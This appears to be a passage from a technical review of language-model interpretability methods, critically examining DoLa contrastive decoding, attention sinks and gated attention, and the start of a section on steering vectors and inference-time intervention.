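Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax when computing DoLa's multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA, according to an appendix to the paper. They did so because it gave better results, raising the LLaMA-7B score from 52.2% to 63.8%. They saw no such benefit on other datasets and kept the softmax there.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Steering off Course* why the softmax matters. A log probability is never positive, so each additional token lowers an answer's total or leaves it unchanged. The raw log-ratios were all positive, which raised the total with each token and gave longer answers an advantage. On a number of TruthfulQA questions, the right answer is the longest.

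The size of this bias is easy to calculate for a uniform early layer. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, $q_M(x)$ is always $1/V$, so the total for an answer of $n$ tokens, all of which pass the cut-off, is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{q_N(x_i)}{1/V} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_N(x_i) + n \ln V.$$

This is the ordinary score plus a bonus for length, which for LLaMA is $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ per token. Ordinary scoring ranks a four-token answer with a log probability of −4 above a nine-token answer with −12. With the bonus, their totals are about 37 and 81, so the longer answer ranks far higher regardless of content.

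Da Silva and colleagues confirmed the bias with a placebo control. They removed the comparison between layers, shifted the last layer's logits upwards by a constant and skipped the softmax. This shift adds no factual information, but it reproduced the original gain on LLaMA 7B and raised MC2 on every other model they tested. The table gives their MC2 scores for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa without softmax | DoLa with softmax | Constant shift only |
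|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

With the softmax restored, LLaMA 7B reaches 0.52, below the 0.64 that Chuang and colleagues reported. Of the other models in the table, only Pythia gains noticeably, and Qwen 2 72B gets much worse. The 70B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 change by less than 0.03. For Qwen 2 7B, the paper gives two baselines, 0.49 and 0.58, so DoLa's 0.51 could be a small gain or a loss.

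Some of these numbers depend heavily on the cut-off. Da Silva and colleagues chose the settings that gave each model its best MC1, which for Qwen 2 72B meant a cut-off of 0.5. At the original 0.1, its MC2 was 0.60, a much smaller drop. Choosing settings this way also raised the score for LLaMA 7B, which was 0.52 with no cut-off but only 0.44 at 0.1.

The gain on FACTOR survived. LLaMA 7B improved from 58% to 63% on the news passages, in line with the original result. None of the other nine models gained more than about a point, and Pythia, the other success on TruthfulQA, lost three. Da Silva and colleagues could not repeat the test with written answers, because OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-3 judge, so their correction leaves those gains untouched. (The paper's tests of function vectors and task vectors, which act on activations, gave similarly uneven results across models.)

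### Right and wrong answers rise together

Da Silva and colleagues also looked for the pattern that DoLa relies on. On TruthfulQA, they measured the probabilities of the correct answer, the incorrect answer and the top token at every layer. In most models, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed near zero through much of the network, then began to rise at the same layer.

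This leaves DoLa with no good layer to choose. Before the rise, both answers have almost no probability, so the early layer can't be used to tell which one is the plausible mistake. After it, both probabilities have already grown. The Seattle example works only because Seattle is already probable in the early layers and Olympia isn't. In OLMo, whose developers published intermediate training checkpoints, the shared rise was already present after 100 billion tokens.

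The curves are averages, so they could hide individual questions that behave like the Seattle example. They also come from the same kind of readout as DoLa, so they show only that the output matrix can't extract information about the answer from early layers. Those layers may still contain it, but DoLa has no other way to read them, so for DoLa the result is as bad as if the information were absent.

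Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, measured how little DoLa gets from them. They took 1,000 trivia questions and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and computed the entropy of its predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x),$$

which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The full model's entropy was 1.37 nats on average, equivalent to an even choice among about four tokens. For the early layer that DoLa selected, it was 11.75 nats. This model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$. In other words, the early layer was almost exactly uniform, and of its 25 most likely tokens, fewer than one on average was also among the full model's top 25.

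DoLa's supposedly dynamic choice of layer hardly varied either. On TruthfulQA, it almost always chose the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when choosing from the upper half of the model and layer 0 when choosing from the lower half. Both results are expected from a rule that favors layers whose predictions are far from a confident prediction.

The flatness may be partly an artefact. The logit lens rescales a vector before multiplying it by the output matrix, but DoLa's published formula omits this step, and Yu and colleagues don't mention it. Early vectors are usually much shorter than late ones, so without rescaling their logits would be small, and a softmax turns small logits into a nearly uniform distribution regardless of what the layer has computed. In the one example that Yu and colleagues plot, the top 25 early logits were all below 0.3. Repeating the measurement with rescaling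 would show how much of the flatness comes from the model.

### Skipping layers instead of stopping early

PruneCD, the replacement that Yu and colleagues propose, keeps the contrast but obtains the weaker prediction differently. It runs the model to the end while skipping a few layers in the middle. To choose them, Yu and colleagues removed one layer at a time and kept those whose removal lowered the MC1 score on TruthfulQA the most. They first narrowed the search to layers that the model could lose with little harm to its fluency. The score for a token is then

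$$\ln p_{\text{full}}(x) - \lambda \ln p_{\text{skipped}}(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast. The weakened model's predictions had an entropy of 2.27 nats and shared 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's. This is much closer to the informative layer in the Seattle example.

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PruneCD beat greedy decoding on all the benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, MC2 rose from 58.6% to 61.7%, and the combined score for written answers rose from 37% to 79%. The second gain is less impressive than it looks because, as Yu and colleagues found, PruneCD often makes the model write "I have no comment" and then explain why it is unsure, which the judges count as both true and informative. Such answers may be better than a bare refusal, but they don't show that the model recovered knowledge. TruthfulQA also guided the choice of layers, so other benchmarks are a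 fairer test.

Across three Llama models, PruneCD added 3 to 5 points on the GSM8K maths problems but only about a point or less on TriviaQA, which simply asks for facts. If the layers PruneCD skips held factual knowledge in particular, TriviaQA should have gained more. The contrast may instead be countering errors that any weakened version of the model would make. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a suitable control. On Mistral 7B, PruneCD again improved GSM8K, but MC2 fell from 65% to 60%.

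Contrasting with a nearly uniform early layer should leave greedy answers almost unchanged, yet in this study Llama 3.1 8B's truth score fell from 89% to 79% with DoLa, and its informativeness rose from 42% to 66%. Something other than the contrast probably caused this, most likely the repetition penalty. The prompt contains the words "I have no comment". If the penalty counts tokens in the prompt as already used, it makes that refusal less likely, which would lower the truth score and raise informativeness, as happened here and with the two smaller Llama models. This explanation works only if the greedy baseline ran without the penalty, which Yu and colleagues don't specify.

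The penalty may also have affected the original results with written answers. Chuang and colleagues found that it helped DoLa but hurt ordinary decoding on the two reasoning benchmarks. They did not report the same comparison for TruthfulQA.

### Placebo controls in models that see images

The most thorough placebo tests of contrastive decoding come from vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes describe objects that aren't there. The methods tested contrast two inputs rather than two layers. Visual contrastive decoding, for instance, runs the model on the real image and on a noisy copy, and penalises words that are still likely given the noisy copy. The results therefore aren't evidence about early layers, but they show how easily a contrastive method can appear to work.

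*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested visual contrastive decoding on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer "yes". On one set of photographs, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" to only 39% of the questions. Visual contrastive decoding raised this to 46%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already answered "yes" too often, the method made it do so even more often, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The method made "yes" more common on both sets, so it improved accuracy only where the model had been answering "yes" too rarely.

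Yin and colleagues tested a deliberately crude rule that made the model answer "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. Across three models and three sets of questions, this rule beat visual contrastive decoding in all nine comparisons, although it does nothing to detect whether the object is there.

Yin and colleagues also tested the plausibility cut-off on its own, which DoLa uses too. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, and "no" is correct. Sampling will give the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The cut-off excludes any answer with less than a tenth of the top answer's probability, here 9.12%, so it removes "yes" and the model always answers "no", as it would with greedy decoding. The cut-off alone added 1.2 to 1.6 points, while full visual contrastive decoding added 1.3 to 2.8. The cut-off therefore accounts for a good part of the gain,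 but less than the "nearly all" that Yin and colleagues claim. On four other benchmarks, greedy decoding did better without a contrast than with one.

DoLa may have benefited in the same way in one test, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers generated with and without it. Chuang and colleagues generated these answers by sampling, so the cut-off alone could have made DoLa's answers more reliable.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, examined the internals of LLaVA-1.5 7B to test whether the correction depends on the error. From layer 8 onwards, a linear probe could detect whether the object was in the image. But when the model wrongly answered "yes", visual contrastive decoding pushed it further towards "yes" in 96.5% of cases. The size of the push was almost unrelated to whether the answer was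 wrong. Ranking answers by the size of the push placed a wrong "yes" above a correct one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The weakened run still contains most of the information about the object, so subtracting one run from the other largely cancels that information.

Bendre and colleagues then replaced the correction with one constant for all 9,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 85.5% with greedy decoding to 86.9%, higher than with any of the three contrastive methods they tested. They chose the constant that scored best on these same questions, which gives it some advantage. For image captions, they replaced the correction with random noise with the same average and spread. Captions mentioned an object that wasn't there 57.2% of the time with visual contrastive decoding, 51.4% with the noise, and 50.0% with greedy decoding.

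### What still speaks for contrasting layers

Researchers continue to develop these methods. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), presents contrastive decoding as one of three main decoding paradigms, and contrasting layers as one of the two branches of contrastive decoding.

The best recent evidence in DoLa's favour comes from *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026). This method chooses the early layer by its attention weights, for example by taking the layer whose attention is most concentrated on a few tokens. This avoids DoLa's preference for flat predictions, and on LLaMA-7B the selected layers varied more. Its MC2 score was 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for DoLa and 40.4% for ordinary decoding.

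These TruthfulQA scores are hard to interpret because Sakai and colleagues follow DoLa's evaluation protocol and don't discuss the softmax. Their results for Mistral 7B suggest that the choice of layer matters little for that model. DoLa and all three attention-based rules raised MC2 from 48.0% to 56.3% or 56.4%, even though they chose layers from different halves of the model. The scores would agree this closely if the early layers' predictions were nearly uniform, but then the gain would have to come from the cut-off or the scoring.

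Their FACTOR results are more persuasive. On the Wikipedia passages, which Da Silva and colleagues did not test, plain DoLa raised Mistral 7B from 60.6% to 64.6% and Gemma 7B from 60.5% to 63.3%. With 2,994 questions, differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. DoLa can therefore help models other than the first LLaMA models, although results on the news passages had suggested otherwise. But the benefit is not dependable, since LLaMA-65B fell from 72.1% to 70.4% on the same Wikipedia passages.

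Contrasting layers sometimes works as its designers intended. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (Sun, Yong and colleagues, 2025) applied DoLa to FLAN-T5, an older type of transformer that reads the prompt with one network and writes with another. One instruction required the word "lacking", which ranked 3,992nd at layer 12, 180th at layer 22 and fifth at the final layer. DoLa moved it into first place. But overall, DoLa helped only the smallest of four models to follow instructions, and made little difference or did harm on the others. Some words do rise late in some models, but too irregularly for a late rise to be a general sign that a word is right.

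Even the gain on FACTOR may not come from contrasting layers. When Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on LLaMA 7B without the cut-off, it scored 58.8% on the news passages, barely above the 58.5% for ordinary decoding. With the cut-off at 0.1, it scored 62.5%. The contrast may need the cut-off to keep out improbable words, as Chuang and colleagues intended. Or the cut-off may produce most of the gain itself, by heavily penalising any continuation that contains a word to which the model assigns a very low probability. Scoring FACTOR with the cut-off but no contrast would distinguish the two explanations, and would take one ordinary pass through the benchmark.

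## Attention that goes to an empty token: fault or working part?

In many large language models, most attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. These weights are part of the model's own computation, and researchers can read them without a lens or a probe. DoLa's main difficulty was with the first premise, because the pattern it relies on may partly come from the readout, but that doubt doesn't arise here. Researchers instead dispute the second premise, that the pattern does harm.

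Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens "attention sinks". In Llama-2-7B, they found heavy attention to the first token in every layer above the bottom two. That token is often just a marker for the start of the text, with no content to pass on. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured how many attention heads in three Llama 3.1 models gave it more than 80% of their weight on average. The share of heads was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B.

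The same tokens often have *massive activations*, a few entries of the residual stream that can be 100,000 times larger than the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in only two dimensions, at the first token and the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly depend on the text.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations help to create sinks. An early MLP writes huge values into the first token's vector, and they stay there until a late layer cancels them by adding their negatives. Before each attention module, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. This makes the first token's other entries tiny, so its vector looks nearly the same in every text and gives the heads a fixed key for their queries to match. The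 first token is suited to this because it can attend only to itself, so the early attention modules process it the same way regardless of what follows. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

Written as formulas, a head's softmax and weighted sum are

$$a_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

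where $x_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $v_j$ its value vector. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels. The scores can therefore express that one token is a better match than another, but not that all of them are bad matches.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Suppose a similar head can attend to three tokens and scores a match 4 and anything else −4. If there is no apostrophe, all three tokens score −4 and each gets a third of the weight. The head then adds the average of three irrelevant vectors to the residual stream.

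An extra logit fixed at zero solves this. It adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{x_k}}.$$

The weights on the real tokens can now sum to less than one, and the remainder goes nowhere.

| Scores | Ordinary softmax | With an extra zero logit | Weight that goes nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −4, −4 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.7%, 1.7%, 1.7% | 94.8% |
| 4, −4, −4 | 99.9%, 0.03%, 0.03% | 98.1%, 0.03%, 0.03% | 1.8% |

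When there is a match, the extra logit makes little difference. When there isn't, the head's output almost vanishes.

A first token with a score of zero and a value vector of zeros would have exactly the same effect, and real sinks come close. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. In the apostrophe head, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. A head that puts 95% of its weight on the sink therefore adds little to the output at that position.

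### Does the sink do harm?

There are three practical complaints about sinks and massive activations. A chat program that discards the oldest text to save memory can make the model's output useless. Massive activations make it hard to store activations in low-precision numbers. Similar outliers in image models spoil the maps that other software uses to locate objects. These problems all arise when people run, compress or build on a trained model, so they don't show that the model would predict text better without sinks.

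Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit *over-mixing*. Attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, and after many layers the vectors can become so alike that the model loses the differences between them. A head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing, which slows the mixing. To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the start marker.

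If this account is right, deeper models and longer texts should produce more sinks. The Llama 3.1 results are consistent with this, although those models differ in more than depth. A cleaner test compared models of about 120 million parameters that differed only in the length of their training texts. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and more common in those trained on longer texts, while all the models reached a similar loss.

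Barbero and colleagues also trained a small model with the start marker always as the first token. Removing the marker after training eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows how much the trained model depends on its sink, but it doesn't show that a model needs sinks to perform well, because this one was never trained on text without the marker. A model trained without a fixed marker formed its sink on whatever token came first and performed just as well.

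Testing whether sinks are necessary requires training models without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this with 7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens of text. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Adding a rescaling step after each module cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and improved perplexity slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8, but sinks remained about as common. Gates on the attention output, described below, nearly eliminated both sinks and massive activations with little effect on perplexity. So neither is necessary for predicting text well, but they don't seem to make predictions much worse either.

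Sinks tend to appear when training goes well. In the same study, badly chosen learning rates led to fewer sinks and higher perplexity, while doubling the training text raised the share of sinks from 46% to 63%.

Experiments on trained models can give a misleading picture of how massive activations and attention sinks depend on each other. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing a single entry of the first token's vector before an early MLP in Llama-3.2-1B eliminated the massive activations and reduced the average attention to the first token in the next layer from 89% to about 46%. But preventing massive activations during training need not halve the sinks too, since the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained with the additional rescaling formed sinks by other means.

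### Keeping the sink or moving it

The simplest fix keeps the sink and changes the software around it. While generating text, a language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, so a program that runs for days must discard some entries. An obvious choice is to keep only those for the most recent tokens.

Xiao and colleagues found that caching only the latest tokens fails as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, but 5.40 with the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. The effect was smaller in Falcon-7B, where perplexity fell from 17.9 to 12.1 when the cache also kept the first tokens.

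This method, StreamingLLM, kept perplexity stable over 4 million tokens and was up to 22 times faster than recomputing the recent text for every new token. It restores the denominator of the softmax but doesn't give the model a longer memory, since the discarded text is gone. According to Xiao and colleagues, the widely used software packages TensorRT-LLM, from NVIDIA, and Transformers, from Hugging Face, have adopted it.

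Xiao and colleagues also trained three models with 160 million parameters to test built-in sinks: an ordinary one, one with the extra zero logit, and one with a learned token at the beginning of every text. The model with the learned token needed only that token in the cache to reach a perplexity of 18.0. The zero-logit model still relied on the first tokens, and without them its perplexity was 29,214. With the first four tokens in the cache, all three models scored about 18.0, so the learned token simplified streaming, but neither sink improved prediction.

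Image models provide a clearer case of harm. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each one as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that in DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, about 2% of the patch vectors, mostly in plain background areas, were roughly ten times longer than normal. Linear probes showed that these vectors had lost information about their own patch but held information about the whole image. A probe identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17% of the time from one ordinary patch vector and 79% of the time from one outlier.

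Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was using uninformative patches as storage. They thought this was harmless in itself but in the wrong place, because it overwrote local detail. Their fix adds a few learned tokens, called *registers*, to the input and discards them at the end. After training with registers, the patches no longer contained outliers.

Registers mainly help software that needs clean local features. On a benchmark for locating objects using a model's features, adding registers raised DINOv2's score from 35% to 55%. DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, rose from 12% to 27%, but OpenCLIP, which learns from images and captions, fell from 39% to 37%. Classification results barely changed for any of the three.

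A model doesn't need to learn to use registers. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP that seemed to drive the outliers. They appended a blank token, copied each neuron's highest activation to it and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the blank token. With the same procedure, DINOv2's object-location score rose from 32% to 54%, close to the 56% of a version trained with registers. Intervening on random neurons had little effect.

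When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero and provided no other place for the outliers, OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying images without further training fell by about 20%. Moving the outliers to the blank token left accuracy unchanged, so the model needed the outliers but could keep them outside the image.

### Closing a head without a sink

Low-precision storage, or *quantization*, saves memory and energy by rounding numbers to a small set of levels, such as the 256 that eight bits provide. In BERT, an early language model, the largest activation was about 735 on average. If the levels have to cover that value, they are at least 2.9 apart, so an ordinary value of 1 rounds to zero.

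*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) explains why training produces such large values. Softmax weights can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores further apart. Because the model rescales vectors before or after attention, large differences between scores require very large activations in an earlier MLP. The paper proposes two ways to avoid these activations while still letting a head produce no output.

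*Clipped softmax* stretches the attention weights slightly, then clips them to the range from 0 to 1. With one of the paper's settings, a weight $a$ becomes $1.03a - 0.03$, so any weight below 2.9% becomes zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each one 0.8%, so its output is zero.

The other change is a *gate*, which multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

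$$\text{gated output} = \sigma(G(h)) \cdot \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here the gate $G$ is a small learned function of the current token's vector $h$. When the gate is near zero, it no longer matters where the attention goes.

The table shows each model's performance at full precision and then at 8 bits. Lower is better for perplexity.

| Model | Ordinary attention | Clipped softmax | Gate |
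|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | 4.49 → 1,294 | 4.39 → 4.52 | 4.45 → 4.65 |
| OPT-125M, perplexity | 15.8 → 21.2 | 16.3 → 37.2 | 15.6 → 16.0 |
| Vision transformer, accuracy | 80.8% → 69.2% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 81.0% → 79.8% |

The differences are small at full precision, and the large benefit comes when the model is compressed. However, clipped softmax made OPT worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. Gates also helped a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, but 8-bit storage still raised its perplexity from 12.2 to 30.0.

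### What gated attention improves

Two years later, a team led by Alibaba's Qwen group tested gates on a much larger scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They compared variants of a 15-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its MLPs for each token, training each variant on 400 billion tokens.

| Variant | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
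|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.03 | 58.8% | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each entry of a head's output | 5.76 | 60.8% | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate per head | 5.79 | 60.1% | 7.3% | 98 |
| Gate that can't fall below 0.5 | 5.90 | 60.1% | 45.1% | 892 |
| No gate, but each head's output rescaled | 5.85 | 60.2% | not reported | not reported |

The most useful comparison is the gate that can't close, which barely changed the sink but gave nearly half of the full gate's improvement in perplexity and more than half of its gain on MMLU. Rescaling the output of each head, without a gate, gave about two thirds of the perplexity gain. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to the nonlinearity that a gate or rescaling step adds. Ordinary attention multiplies each token's vector by the value matrix and later by an output matrix, with no nonlinear step between them, so together they can do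 no more than a single low-rank matrix.

A good part of the gain in *accuracy* therefore does not come from removing the sink. The gain looks real, because adding query heads with as many parameters as the largest gate improved perplexity much less, to 5.95. But the table has one score per variant and no repeated seeds. The benefit was also smaller in models that use all their weights for every token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues compared these at equal parameter counts, and the gate lowered perplexity by 0.8% to 3.6%, with the smallest gain in the longest training run.

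The evidence on stability is stronger. In a 48-layer model, raising the learning rate by 50% made ordinary training diverge, while the gated model trained normally and did slightly better than at the lower rate. A simpler change, rescaling each module's output before adding it to the residual stream, helped almost as much. In a shorter run at the same high rate, it lowered perplexity from 9.2 to 7.4, compared with 7.3 for the gate.

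On long texts, gates made little difference until the models' position scheme was stretched beyond their training length. On RULER, a benchmark of tasks with long inputs, models with and without gates scored 79.8% and 79.5% at 32,000 tokens, the longest texts they had trained on. Qiu, Wang and colleagues then used a method called YaRN to stretch the position scheme to 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length, the gated model scored 59% and the ordinary one 32%. The stretch also halved the ordinary model's score at 32,000 tokens. The sink seems to have done serious harm, but only after the position scheme changed.

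### Sinks and gates in released models

Several released models now include a fix of this kind. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, from August 2025, have a learned version of the extra logit. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes the calculation. Each head has its own number $s$, which enters the softmax like the score of an additional token:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_k e^{x_k}}.$$

The model discards the weight on the additional entry and doesn't rescale the others. With $s = 0$, this is the formula from the apostrophe example. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the number lets a head attend to no token, but its description of the architecture doesn't compare the model with one that lacks this number. gpt-oss plausibly needs it because attention in alternate layers reaches back only 128 tokens, so in a longer text the heads in those layers can't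 use the first token as a sink.

A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), lists the same device in the model MiMo-V2-Flash. The Qwen group instead built the gate into Qwen3-Next. The group's paper *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest activation in Qwen3-Next's residual stream is 38.5, while the earlier Qwen3-235B-A22B has one above 1,000. Adoption suggests that developers found the change worthwhile, but it doesn't show which benefit persuaded them.

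Researchers disagree about whether the learned logit removes sinks. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that gpt-oss has neither attention sinks on real tokens nor massive activations, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds sinks at the start marker of gpt-oss-20b, particularly in the middle layers. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements, since Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged their attention maps over all layers, which could hide a pattern in only some of them.

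*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys* also suggests why sinks might survive. The extra logit has no value vector, so a head can use it to add nothing but not to add a constant, while a real first token allows both. This would also explain why the small model that Xiao and colleagues trained with a zero logit still relied on its first tokens. If so, these fixes replace only part of what the sink does.

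Two papers question how useful the gate is. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that the gate's additional layer uses more memory during training, and reports methods that reach a comparable loss without it. One of these methods, a form of masking, strengthens the sink while keeping activations small, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the sink itself limits a model's performance. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the main evidence for gates stops at 15 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens, well short of the model sizes and text lengths now in use.

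### Suppressing a sink compared with replacing it

The fixes that worked best gave the model another way to do what the sink already did. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested this by training models with 2 billion parameters and capping the values in the residual stream. Ordinary training diverged with a cap of 100 and finished with a slightly higher loss with a cap of 1,000. When the attention modules had gates, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the loss was only 0.003 higher than without the cap. The large values had served a function, and once the gates served it instead, the model performed almost as well without large values.

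Qiu, Huang and colleagues describe this function as rescaling. A large score on the first token shrinks the weights of all other tokens, and a huge entry in a vector shrinks the other entries when the model rescales the vector. Gates do this explicitly, but they don't replace every outlier. Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss both still have a few dimensions with unusually large values at nearly every token, which seem to serve a similar purpose in the rescaling steps between modules.

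The results of Zhao and colleagues support the same conclusion. In their comparison, scoring every token separately badly hurt accuracy. This method removes the need for a sink, because the weights no longer have to sum to one, but it also removes the competition between tokens. Softpick, which keeps a shared denominator but lets the weights sum to less than one, improved accuracy.

How much a model loses without any rescaling is less clear. Qiu, Huang and colleagues replaced the rescaling steps between modules with a function that treats each entry separately. Training worked only at a much lower learning rate, and the loss was 0.26 higher, a large difference. Sun, Canziani and colleagues made a similar replacement in their 7B model, and perplexity did not get worse. Their learning rate was already about fourteen times lower than the one Qiu, Huang and colleagues used for ordinary models,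 so the outliers may matter mainly for fast training.

It may also be possible to improve sinks without removing them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer in which the first token's vector becomes almost identical across texts. Slightly loosening this uniformity improved performance, which suggests that sinks carry a useful signal but do some harm when the vector varies too little. But a fix based on one model's sinks may not transfer to another. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that removing a constant the model adds to its queries is enough to shrink the sink drastically, and many newer models have no such constant.

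## Adding directions to the activations to bring out what a model knows

Testing a change to attention means training new models, whereas trying a steering vector takes far less compute. Steering vectors are usually meant to fix the apparent deficiency that DoLa also addressed, in which a model contains the right information but gives a wrong answer. If a probe can detect from the activations whether an answer is true, it seems natural to push the activations in the "true" direction.

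This reasoning depends on the third premise, that changing the part in question changes the model's behaviour as intended. That premise failed for the earlier Dallas prompt, where "Texas" was readable at the final position but replacing it there almost never changed the capital the model named.

### How to build and apply a steering vector

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) uses a popular method called contrastive activation addition. The method starts with questions that have two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour of interest, such as flattering the user. The model processes each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. As usual, the steering vector is the average difference between the two residual streams, taken here at the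 letter's position in one layer.

The two prompts differ only in the letter, so most of what the activations have in common cancels. The letters should cancel too, because A and B stand for the behaviour about equally often.

To steer, one multiplies the vector by a strength $\lambda$ and adds it to the activations in the same layer, at the last position of a new prompt. The choice of layer matters a great deal, and Tan and colleagues tried every layer on separate validation questions. Layer 13 worked best for Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and the best layer varied little between behaviours.

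They then varied $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the wanted letter minus the logit of the other. The *steerability* is the slope of a straight line fitted to these measurements. A slope of 2 means that raising $\lambda$ by 1 increases the difference by 2, and a negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

### Inference-time intervention and representation engineering

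*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to steer a model towards the truth. Li and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B questions from TruthfulQA together with true or false answers, and trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head to tell the true answers from the false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. The model's own answers were true much less often, with a gap that Li and colleagues put at 40 percentage points. They concluded that the model contains information about truth that it doesn't use when answering.

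The gap between the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's written answers overstates how much correct information the model encodes but leaves out of those answers. The probe judges finished answers and would be right half the time by guessing, whereas a model that has to write an answer doesn't have that baseline. The probe was also trained on labelled examples of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

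The intervention picks the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts the output of each one:

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

Here $z$ is the head's output, $\theta$ is the unit vector pointing from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. Li and colleagues settled on $\alpha = 15$, so each chosen head's output shifts by fifteen standard deviations, well outside its normal range. The shift is the same for every input, so it can be built into the model's weights without adding computation.

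In the main results, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% on Vicuna, two chatbots based on LLaMA. Li and colleagues also compared the intervention with simpler methods on LLaMA-7B, giving each one 5% of the questions to learn from.

| Method | Truth and informativeness | Multiple-choice accuracy |
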